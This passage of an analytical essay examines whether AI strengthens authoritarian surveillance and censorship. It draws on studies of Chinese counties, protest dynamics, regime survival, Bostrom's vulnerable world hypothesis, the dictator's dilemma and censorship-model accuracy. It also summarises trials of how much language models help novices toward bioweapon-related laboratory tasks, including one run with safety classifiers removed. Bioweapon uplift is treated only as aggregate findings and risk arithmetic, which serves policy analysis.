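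Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the counties with the first-stage system. After the camera pilots, hospital beds fell by 2.4% in relative terms, and grain production, which Xu uses as a sign of government support for farming, fell by 4.7%. The combined shortfall in welfare, education and agricultural spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. Xu takes this as evidence that officials were replacing benefits with repression, since paying for more police alone would not have required such a large saving.

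Xu's work supports the claim that surveillance helps police find and remove potential organisers. However, much of the system predates modern AI, and he did not measure protest. His results also suggest how suppression could make later unrest more likely. Arrests remove people with low thresholds for joining a protest, but slower growth in benefits may give everyone else more reason to be angry and so lower their thresholds. Xu expects moderates to stay at home if no radicals are free to organise them, but if a fire or a bank failure brought new people into the street, more of their neighbours might be willing to follow.

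By 2017 the pilot counties no longer detained more political prisoners than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but he cannot tell from his data which is right. The first explanation would be good for the regime, while the second would mean that its tools had become less informative.

### When surveillance does not bring calm

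*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) used declassified records from communist Poland to show that surveillance by secret police officers led communities to organise more protests, although they engaged in less sabotage.

The government might have sent officers to places that were already rebellious. To allow for this, the researchers used the location of corruptible Catholic priests, who had helped to recruit secret police agents in the 1950s. According to Broadstreet's *Does Surveillance Work?*, whether a community had such a priest was arguably a matter of chance, and the link between surveillance and protest remained. The method works only if these priests affected later protests solely through the secret police, which is a demanding assumption in a country where the Church was so important to the opposition. In 2024, Hager and Krakowski published a correction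 of three errors in the article.

The threshold model can explain the difference between protest and sabotage. A saboteur works alone, so a greater risk of discovery deters him. A protester is safer in a large crowd, and if surveillance makes enough people angry, the crowd may grow despite the risk. Where anyone might be a police informer, protesting openly can also help people show their neighbours which side they are on.

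AI surveillance may provoke less anger than a secret police officer in the village. Xu argues that digital surveillance is easier to disguise and relies on fewer human agents. But a government loses some of that advantage when it displays debtors' faces on billboards, and a system that flags the wrong people will create new grievances.

Recent evidence from China is also less reassuring for the government than *AI-tocracy* might suggest. Carrozza and colleagues report that, according to the China Dissent Monitor, incidents of public dissent have kept rising as digital control has deepened. Many concern unpaid wages, seized land or local corruption, which surveillance does not fix. In 2022 opposition to Covid lockdowns grew over several months and ended in the "white paper" protests, in which people directly criticised the central leadership. Censorship did not prevent these protests, and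 Carrozza and colleagues suggest that people can infer from a post's deletion that something important has happened.

Protests can increase even while surveillance suppresses some of them, and Carrozza and her co-authors accept that this may be happening. Without surveillance, there might have been far more protests. The increase is still evidence against the stronger claim that a government with enough cameras can stop people from taking to the streets.

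Outside China, protesters have changed their methods. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) compares Turkey, Serbia and Georgia and finds that protest continued under surveillance but became more fragmented, with people hiding their identities and choosing carefully when to be seen. Participation depended more on how much risk each person could tolerate. These changes may help a government in the short term, since a small group of masked people is less likely to attract cautious citizens than an open march. They also make a protest movement harder to measure from outside.

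Governments that prevent protests may become less able to predict the next one. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, distinguish between suppressing a protest once it has begun and preventing it, for example by blocking off a square. In their model, prevention makes protest less predictable. This may be because police prevent the protests they can foresee, so the ones that still happen are disproportionately those nobody expected. A government could then face fewer protests but be less prepared for each one.

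### Do fewer protests make a regime last longer?

The best cross-country test of the whole argument is *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). It scored dictatorships on six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing foreign platforms with government-controlled ones. It then tested whether changes in the score predicted protest and the fall of regimes between 2001 and 2017.

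When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%. In Cambodia, for example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook after a disputed election in 2013, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a team to monitor opponents online. The country had 36 protests in 2014 and only one in 2017. But the government also used force against protesters, so the digital measures don't explain the whole decline. Frantz and colleagues found that more digital repression led to more torture and political killing across countries, apparently because dictators used digital tools to choose whom to target.

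The results on survival are much weaker. Dictatorships with a digital repression score one unit higher were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall in a given year, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. However, this result was not statistically significant under other standard methods. The estimate was close to zero in comparisons of the same regime over time, which are a better guide to cause and effect.

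Their data also give a rough estimate of how much surveillance could help dictatorships survive by preventing protest. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017. If a dictatorship's average risk of falling is 3.7% a year, protests account for about 0.85 percentage points of that risk. If surveillance prevented all of those falls and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would drop to about 2.85%, and the time for half of a group of regimes to fall would rise from about 18 years to 24.

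No study has found an effect anywhere near that large. Suppose digital repression lowers the chance of a protest in a given year from 58% to 53%, and reduces the number of regimes that protests bring down by the same proportion. The half-life would then rise by four or five months. If we borrow a figure from *AI-tocracy* and suppose instead that AI prevents a quarter of those falls, the half-life would rise by a little over a year. Frantz and colleagues had only 41 regime collapses in their data, so they could hardly have detected changes this small. Their finding of no clear effect is therefore weak evidence that the effect is zero.

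The same calculation casts doubt on the 1.3-point difference between regimes, because that difference is larger than the entire risk from protest. If the difference is real, most regimes with high digital repression must also have survived for other reasons. Some, including those of China and North Korea, were already unusually durable.

These figures may understate the importance of protest. Elections ended about as many dictatorships as protests did in this period, and some of those elections were held because of mass protests or during them. If surveillance prevented every fall by protest or election, the half-life would be about 34 years. Protests can also persuade officers to launch a coup. Xu adds that rulers who can stop opposition early may depend less on the army, which would reduce the risk of a coup, though he leaves this for future research.

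Even so, a fall in the number of protests is a poor measure of how much safer a regime has become. Iran and Zimbabwe had protests every year from 2000 to 2017, and neither regime fell. A protest threatens a regime when it grows large enough to make soldiers and officials reconsider whom they support, which is rare. Surveillance that prevents a hundred protests over wages but fails to prevent one of these will look successful in almost any study.

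Digital repression did not prevent the fall of Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia. On Frantz and colleagues' index, the regime had the third-highest average level of digital repression of all the dictatorships they ranked, after North Korea and Turkmenistan and ahead of China. Anyone judging it by its control of the internet would have expected it to last. However, its tools were cruder than facial recognition, and one case cannot show that better tools would have failed.

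## Whether central control is needed to prevent catastrophe

If technology ever let a handful of people kill millions, even a government that voters could remove might have reason to watch everyone closely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It is the strongest argument for central control that does not depend on a ruler's own interests, such as preventing protest.

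### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicists who discovered the easy method could not keep it secret for long, because others would work it out, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from circulation. Some people would use the bomb for extortion or revenge, or to see what happened. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, police raid private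 homes, and people found with banned materials may be executed on the spot.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

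- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

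Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, which differ in how much the surveillance of individuals would help.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Bostrom's example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups with extreme motives | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | Yes, it is his main remedy |
| 2a | Powerful states with strong incentives to attack | Whichever side launches its nuclear weapons first survives | Probably not, and it could make war more likely |
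| 2b | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Usually unnecessary, since states can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | Nobody intends it, and responsible people overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the planet | Little |

He proposes two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to stop states from using weapons of mass destruction and to make every state police its own population. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

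Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

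He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not recommend building such a system, and he gives no verdict on whether the benefits of such control outweigh its dangers. It could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure. Even a system that a well-meaning government built and left switched off would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

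The argument for surveillance therefore needs more than the hypothesis. It holds only if mass destruction becomes easy, some people are willing to attempt it, nothing less than near-total monitoring would stop them, and the monitoring is competent and lasts as long as the danger.

### Is mass destruction becoming cheap?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was moving towards Bostrom's scenario of easily made nuclear weapons. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, also warned against relying too much on governance. Concern has since shifted to biological weapons, which could spread by themselves, and AI might supply the expertise that an attacker lacks.

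AI helps novices a great deal on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times). The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, so the novices were not making full use of them.

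In a laboratory, AI gave novices almost no help. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them access to leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

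AI may still have helped people in the trial. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

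How much later models could help novices depends on why the novices in the trial failed. If they failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice, better advice would not help them much. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. An analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found frequent bad advice. More accurate models could remove that obstacle, so a trial of models from mid-2025 is only weak reassurance about the models of late 2026. High test scores are also weak evidence of how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities before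 the trial began.

An attacker would also need to do much more than the participants attempted. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that the trial used a pathogen simpler than influenza and did not cover releasing it. She argues that a long chain of difficult steps protects the public, because every step must succeed. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has a 0.8% chance. Making one step certain to succeed raises that to only 1.6%.

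However, the same arithmetic makes AI dangerous if it helps with every step. If AI made each of the seven steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, each would have a 70% chance and the whole plan about an 8% chance, ten times as high as before. The trial provides no evidence of such compounding, since people with AI did no better on the core sequence as a whole. But so few people completed it that the trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

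Cyberattacks are already cheap enough that people launch them for money, out of political conviction or out of curiosity. Bostrom mentions hackers who disabled a city's services to extort a ransom, and China's security minister has warned that AI is making cyberattacks cheaper. Yet these attacks have been far less destructive than a nuclear weapon. A technology must be both easy to use and extremely harmful to count as what Bostrom calls a black ball, and so far there is good evidence only that AI is lowering some barriers to attack.

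### How many people would try?

Successful biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, who founded an organisation that studies long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people do not want to commit terrorism and that "they're busy". The few people who want to commit it rarely have the expertise for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI could give that expertise to a potentially large number of malicious but otherwise average people.

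Past attacks don't show how many people would commit mass destruction if they could, because an attack requires ability as well as intent. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, sought both nuclear and biological weapons, as did al-Qaeda. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. His figure is a guess, but even a much lower rate would mean hundreds of people worldwide.

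Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how many people would have to use a future weapon to devastate civilisation, and the number could be anywhere from one to 100,000. Halving the number of willing people would prevent the devastation only if the number required fell between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving would reduce the risk by roughly 5% to 10% over a range of three to six orders, as Bostrom suggests.

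The number of people who want to destroy civilisation may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarianism helps to create such people, and that expanded surveillance could therefore radicalise more of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A fictional example can't show how often this happens. If Bostrom's reasoning about halving the group is right, doubling it would raise the risk only modestly, so the effect would not by itself defeat the case for effective surveillance.

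### The controller as a source of risk

Suppose 10,000 people or groups could use a dangerous technology. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5% a year. If a central authority stops 99% of attempts, the risk falls to about 0.1%.

The central authority could itself cause a catastrophe, either by abusing its power or because the system everyone depends on fails. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the authority would be ten times as dangerous as the people it watches.

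| Policy | Yearly risk from attackers | Yearly risk from the controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Central monitoring that stops 99% of attempts | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Other measures that stop 90% of attempts | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The numbers are invented, but they help clarify the dispute. In this example, central monitoring is far better than doing nothing, and would remain so until the risk from the controller itself reached about 9.4% a year. But it is no better than a less effective measure that creates no dangerous controller. Halving the risk from the controller would nearly halve the total risk, while raising monitoring's success rate from 99% to 99.9% would reduce it very little.

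The answer changes if each attacker has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The risk without any control would then be only 1% a year, and a controller with a 1% risk of its own would cancel the entire benefit. The case for central control is therefore much stronger after a black ball has appeared than before.

Bostrom replies that waiting could be fatal. If someone posted simple instructions for a devastating weapon online, a government might have only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build a reliable monitoring system, so the system would have to exist in advance. But society would then bear the risk from the controller during all the years before the weapon technology appears, and it may never appear. If that risk were 1% a year, the chance of disaster over 30 years would be 26%. A system on standby should be safer than one in full use, and Bostrom suggests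 that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more reckless one begun in a crisis. Both points could be right, but they depend on who controls the system decades later.

The monitoring must also last, because people would still know how to make a weapon after the government that policed it fell. A collapse could therefore expose everyone to the original danger at a time of disorder. Helbing (2013), in *Qualified Trust, not Surveillance, is the Basis of a Stable Society*, claims that societies based on surveillance and punishment cannot last. If he is right, central control would only postpone a permanent danger. A system that did last could protect people from terrorists, but it could also keep a tyranny in power. Even a steady 1.1% annual risk of catastrophe would amount to a 67% chance within a century.

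### Alternatives to watching everyone

Bostrom considers several measures short of mass surveillance, such as keeping dangerous knowledge secret, restricting materials and threatening attackers with punishment. He finds that each would work against some technologies and fail against others. Other scientists may rediscover a secret, and punishment does not deter someone willing to die. His argument for near-total monitoring is therefore that nothing else gives general protection, including against weapons nobody has yet imagined. It does not follow that a government needs such monitoring against every weapon it actually faces.

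In biology, controlling materials looks more promising than watching people. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. Inspectors could then monitor those companies instead of billions of homes. Homeland Security News Wire lists new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA as a measure to deter bioterrorism. This approach fails if the necessary materials are already everywhere, like the glass and metal in Bostrom's example, or if an attacker can order from a country with weaker rules.

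Several imperfect barriers can together be very effective. If one measure stops 90% of attempts and a second stops 90% of those that get past it, together they stop 99%, as many as the central monitor in the example. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND recommends layering limits on access to AI, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and plans for deterrence and response. The calculation is optimistic because an attacker clever enough to get past the first barrier is more likely than average to get past the second. But a central monitor would face clever attackers too, and they would have just one system to study.

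Ćirković proposes to start earlier, by mapping which future technologies are likely to be dangerous so that governments can restrict only those. Such a map might prevent a great deal of intrusive policing, but an accurate one would also help anyone looking for a weapon. Experts can also be badly wrong about what an invention will do. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear bomb would release 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15.

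#### Defence spread among many people

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, wants to make attacks less harmful without giving one authority control over everybody. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technology in general, but favouring inventions that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. Defensive inventions against a pandemic might include better air filters and faster detection of outbreaks. If defences stopped 90% of attacks from becoming catastrophes, they would achieve as much as the third policy in the table, without anyone having to identify the attackers.

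The d/acc proposal builds on Bostrom's 2002 principle that societies should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. But Bostrom thinks the principle is insufficient, because some weapons, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may always be easier to use than to defend against. Private buyers will also tend to underinvest in defence, since an air filter that stops one infection also protects strangers who did not pay for it. Governments can subsidise filters without watching anyone, but d/acc still involves some central power. Buterin has discussed a temporary "soft pause" on AI hardware as an emergency measure, which someone would need the authority to impose.

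D/acc is most convincing where defences work against many different attacks and do not need a central operator. Clean air protects people from natural diseases as well as engineered ones, so it would be worth having even if no black ball ever appeared. Few surveillance systems on the scale of Bostrom's would be worth having in that case.

#### Overlapping centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority overlap and each makes some decisions independently. Her paper *Beyond Markets and States* draws on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always protect shared resources better than the people who use them. In experiments, letting people talk to one another was enough to reduce overharvesting.

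Her evidence applies best to Bostrom's Type 2b, where damage builds up from many small actions. Farmers who share a canal can find out which neighbours take too much water and can survive a few of them, but they could not survive a neighbour who released a sufficiently deadly virus. Successful cooperation over water is therefore little evidence that local groups could prevent a Type 1 catastrophe.

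Dividing authority may be more useful for restraining the controller. Bostrom suggests a design he calls "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before a surveillance system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. If these bodies were really independent, a single corrupt leader could not use the system against the public. But needing several permissions would also slow the response to an attack, and under pressure the bodies might start approving every request. The design might reduce the risk the controller poses from 1% to 0.1%, or hardly at all, depending more on politics than on cryptography.

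#### Avoiding both chaos and tyranny

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation, argues that societies face two bad outcomes. If dangerous technologies spread without restraint, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe. But a central authority with enough power to prevent this is likely to become oppressive. He calls these outcomes "attractors", conditions towards which events tend to move, and says people need to create a "third attractor" that avoids both.

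He is right that a policy has to limit both risks, as the calculation above illustrates, but a third option may not exist. If a technology were so cheap and destructive that only central monitoring could contain it, people might have to choose the lesser danger. Nothing about AI or biology has yet shown that the world is in that position, and measures such as screening DNA orders or cleaning the air would be useful either way.

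The two outcomes can also occur together. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, police surveillance becomes brutal while cities are still being destroyed. He observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Better control at home might therefore help governments fight one another, and a system that caught every terrorist would not stop two governments from going to war.

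## Whether a controlling government can know what its people think

A government that wants to stop unrest has to know who opposes it, but people who fear punishment have good reason to hide their views. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating in public a view that one does not hold in private, usually from fear. For example, people may cheer at a rally they would rather have skipped, or falsely tell a pollster that they admire the president.

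In 1998 another economist, Ronald Wintrobe, described the resulting problem for rulers, which he called the dictator's dilemma. Repression protects a ruler but also hides from him how much opposition he faces, so the rulers people fear most may know the least about who threatens them.

The best-known example comes from Romania. In August 1968 Nicolae Ceaușescu denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in Bucharest's Palace Square, and tens of thousands of people cheered. In December 1989 he spoke there again, to condemn unrest in Timișoara. Party officials had gathered the crowd, but this time people jeered, and a video of the speech shows his shock. Four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes him as a victim of the problem Wintrobe identified.

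The case doesn't fit the theory perfectly. Soldiers had already shot protesters in Timișoara, so Ceaușescu knew he had enemies and was not relying on applause alone. His mistake was to trust a crowd his own officials had assembled.

### A ruler who has to guess

Gehlbach and colleagues turned the dilemma into a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular with the public. The game has three steps:

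1. Both sides see a public signal, such as how people behave at a rally. A popular ruler always gets a show of support. An unpopular ruler gets one only if people hide their discontent.
2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces in advance. This is costly, but it guarantees that he survives.
3. The opposition sees what he has done and decides whether to challenge him, which has a cost of its own. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

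Repression makes mobilising people cheaper, because the government already pays the security forces. But it also makes a show of support less informative, because more people find it safer to pretend.

Suppose holding power is worth 1, the ruler has a 0.3 chance of being popular, and mounting a challenge reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.4. Let x measure how repressive the regime is. For simplicity, x is both the chance that people hide their discontent with an unpopular ruler and the payoff the ruler gets if he mobilises. At x = 0.4, an unpopular ruler sees a false show of support 40% of the time, and mobilising leaves him with 40% of the value of power.

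If people show their discontent, the ruler and the opposition both know that he is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. A show of support is harder to interpret. The chance that it is genuine is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). If this chance is below 0.6, the opposition will challenge a ruler who has not mobilised, because the challenge is then worthwhile. The ruler will risk not mobilising if the chance is at least x.

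| Repressiveness | What happens after a show of support | Ruler's overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0.286 | The opposition believes it and stays at home, so the ruler has no need to mobilise | 100% |
| x between 0.286 and 0.475 | The ruler gambles that it is genuine, and the opposition challenges him | Falls from 80% to 67% as x rises |
| x above 0.475 | The ruler does not trust it and mobilises | 100%, at a cost |

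At x = 0.4, a show of support has a 52% chance of being genuine. The ruler's expected payoff is 0.52 from gambling and 0.4 from mobilising, so he gambles. He loses power only if he is unpopular (a 70% chance) and people hide it (a 40% chance). The probability of both is 28%, so he survives 72% of the time.

The danger is greatest for a moderately repressive ruler. A very repressive ruler knows even less about his people, but he can protect himself as if they all hated him. That protection costs money. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

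A ruler who could choose x freely would avoid intermediate values. His expected payoff at x = 0.286 is 0.643, after subtracting his losses from crackdowns, so more repression would benefit him only if he could raise x above 0.643. But building a security force takes time, and a ruler may have to rely on the one he inherited.

The game's weakest assumption is that mobilising always works. Ceaușescu's rule ended after the army changed sides, and a ruler whose soldiers might do the same is not safe even when x is high.

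### How AI could change the gamble

In the game, one number determines both how often people hide their discontent and how easily the ruler can mobilise. AI could change one without changing the other. The cases below keep the ruler's chance of being popular at 0.3 and the cost of a challenge at 0.4, but Gehlbach and colleagues did not analyse them.

| What AI does | Chance that discontent stays hidden | Payoff from mobilising | Ruler's chance of survival |
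|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 72% |
| Exposes discontent to both sides | 0.2 | 0.4 | 100% |
| Frightens people into hiding it more | 0.6 | 0.4 | 58% |
| Makes mobilising cheaper | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100%, with the forces always mobilised |
| Tells only the ruler whether he is popular | 0.4 | 0.4 | 88% |

In the last case, a ruler who knows the truth can still fall because he does not always mobilise when he is unpopular. If he did, he would always survive, but the opposition would learn that a ruler who had not mobilised must be popular, and it would stop challenging such a ruler. An unpopular ruler would then be tempted to save the cost of mobilising. In equilibrium, he sometimes bluffs and the opposition sometimes challenges him. When people hide their discontent with an unpopular ruler, which happens in 28% of cases, he bluffs 71% of the time by not mobilising, and the opposition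 then challenges him 60% of the time. He therefore falls in 0.28 × 0.71 × 0.6, or 12%, of all cases.

Better information solves only part of a ruler's problem, because the opposition still doubts that his support is real. AI could also make him safer just by making crackdowns easier, even if he learns nothing about his people. But if its main effect is that people learn to hide their views, it could leave him worse off.

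### What people reveal without speaking

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) quotes and rejects the historian Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 argument that AI would give dictatorships an advantage. Harari argued that dictatorships had always wanted to concentrate information in one place, which was a handicap in the twentieth century because nobody could process so much of it. He thought machine learning might turn this into a strength by letting governments work out what people want from what they say and do, and then manipulate those wants.

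Harari's argument is strongest for passive data, such as records of purchases, journeys and searches, which can be collected without asking people their opinion. People can easily lie to a pollster, but few can keep up a false pattern of travel and spending for years. A government could notice that workers in one city were withdrawing their savings, or that more people were searching for ways around its internet filters, before anyone complained in public.

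A government that knows what people do can still be wrong about what they think. Software that sorts people into loyal and disloyal usually needs examples of each. In a repressive state, those examples come from past arrests and from what people have said under pressure, so the software may learn to identify the people police would suspect rather than those who are disloyal. Even an accurate record of each person's opinions would not show whether they would protest, since that depends on how many others they expect to join, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

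People can also change their behaviour once they know the government uses it to judge what they think. They might leave their phones at home or stop searching for banned topics. A government would probably learn most from kinds of data that its citizens did not yet know it was using, and would learn less each time it openly acted on that data.

### Yang's censorship experiment

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested a narrower version of the opposing view, that repression spoils the data AI learns from. He called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in 2023, according to an abstract reproduced in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

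Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and ran them through a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. This let him approximate real censors' methods and examine how well AI could do their work when its training data came from people who were already censoring themselves.

Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025) that the AI's accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell further in political crises. Governments most need their censors in a crisis, but that is also when people start to write things they had kept to themselves, which the AI has therefore never seen.

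More Chinese data barely helped. To see why, suppose people would write 10,000 critical posts in every million if they were free to, but fear stops them from writing 99% of these. The remaining 100 are probably the mildest. Collecting ten million posts instead of one million would yield 1,000 critical posts, but they would still be mild, so the AI would learn little about what furious people write.

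According to Farrell, accuracy improved much more when Yang added uncensored Twitter posts by Chinese speakers on similar subjects. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) argue more broadly that data from democracies are valuable for AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. Free countries may therefore be helping those governments train their censorship AI.

Foreign data may not fully correct the problem. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, writes that in simulations such data did not make up for the distortions in domestic data. People in China use puns and coded references that may never appear on Western sites. Law's claim is compatible with Yang's result, because foreign data can greatly improve a system and still leave it worse than one trained on honest speech from inside the country.

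The experiment is good evidence that repression can make AI worse at censorship. Purdue University (2025), where Yang works, says the *American Journal of Political Science* will publish it. But the experiment measures how well AI recognises sensitive posts, not how well a ruler knows public opinion or how long he stays in power. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and for most of that time there was no social media to analyse.

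A censor that misses posts may help the ruler by letting him see that people are angry. In Gehlbach and colleagues' game-theoretic model, an unpopular ruler is safe when discontent becomes public, because he then knows that he must mobilise. But angry citizens also learn from these posts that they are not alone, so the ruler benefits only if he can react before they do.

### Have large language models solved the data problem?

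Yang had reported his main findings by 2023, and language models have become far more capable since then. There is good reason to think they have made his result less important. Their training text is enormous and much of it comes from countries with a free press, so many models have already been trained on the kind of material that helped most in his experiment. A censor can also tell a model in ordinary words what to look for, without first collecting thousands of examples.

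Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese Communist Party uses large language models to automate censorship and has created markets that reward private companies for developing better censorship tools. But human reviewers are still needed, which suggests that the models do not yet understand everything Chinese users write.

An incident in September 2025 suggests how quickly the combined system can react. At a military parade in Beijing, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Discussion of the subject surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. Law describes a user who sent a colleague a joke about immortality on the messaging app WeChat. The joke disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. The episode shows that the censors could adapt to a new subject fast enough to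 block private messages about it, though they could have done this with a simple list of banned words rather than a language model.

New kinds of speech are harder to anticipate. The blank sheets held up in the "white paper" protests had no words to flag. A modern model could recognise the gesture once somebody explained it, but many people might have seen it by then.

Language models also absorb censorship from their training text. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it. One set was trained on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and the other on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy and collective action.

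Foreign models have a similar problem. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet that used 6,051 prompts covering 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English. This bias does not show that the models would be poor censors, because a model that describes a government favourably may still be very good at detecting insults to it.

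In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that neither new algorithms nor more computing power and data can solve the problem. His dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, includes experiments on commercial AI systems and open-source language models, and concludes that authoritarian politics both increases and limits AI's usefulness for repression.

Large language models have probably weakened Yang's result as a claim about censorship. Repeating his experiment with a current model on posts from a recent crisis would test this directly, by showing whether accuracy still falls as repression rises. The models do much less to weaken the broader claim that a repressive government doesn't know what its people think, because even if a model can interpret every critical post, it cannot count the people who keep their criticism to themselves.

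Chatbots might partly fill that gap, because people often ask a machine questions they would not ask a neighbour. A government that could read those conversations would learn a great deal, at least until people found out it was reading them.

### Advisers who confirm the ruler's mistakes

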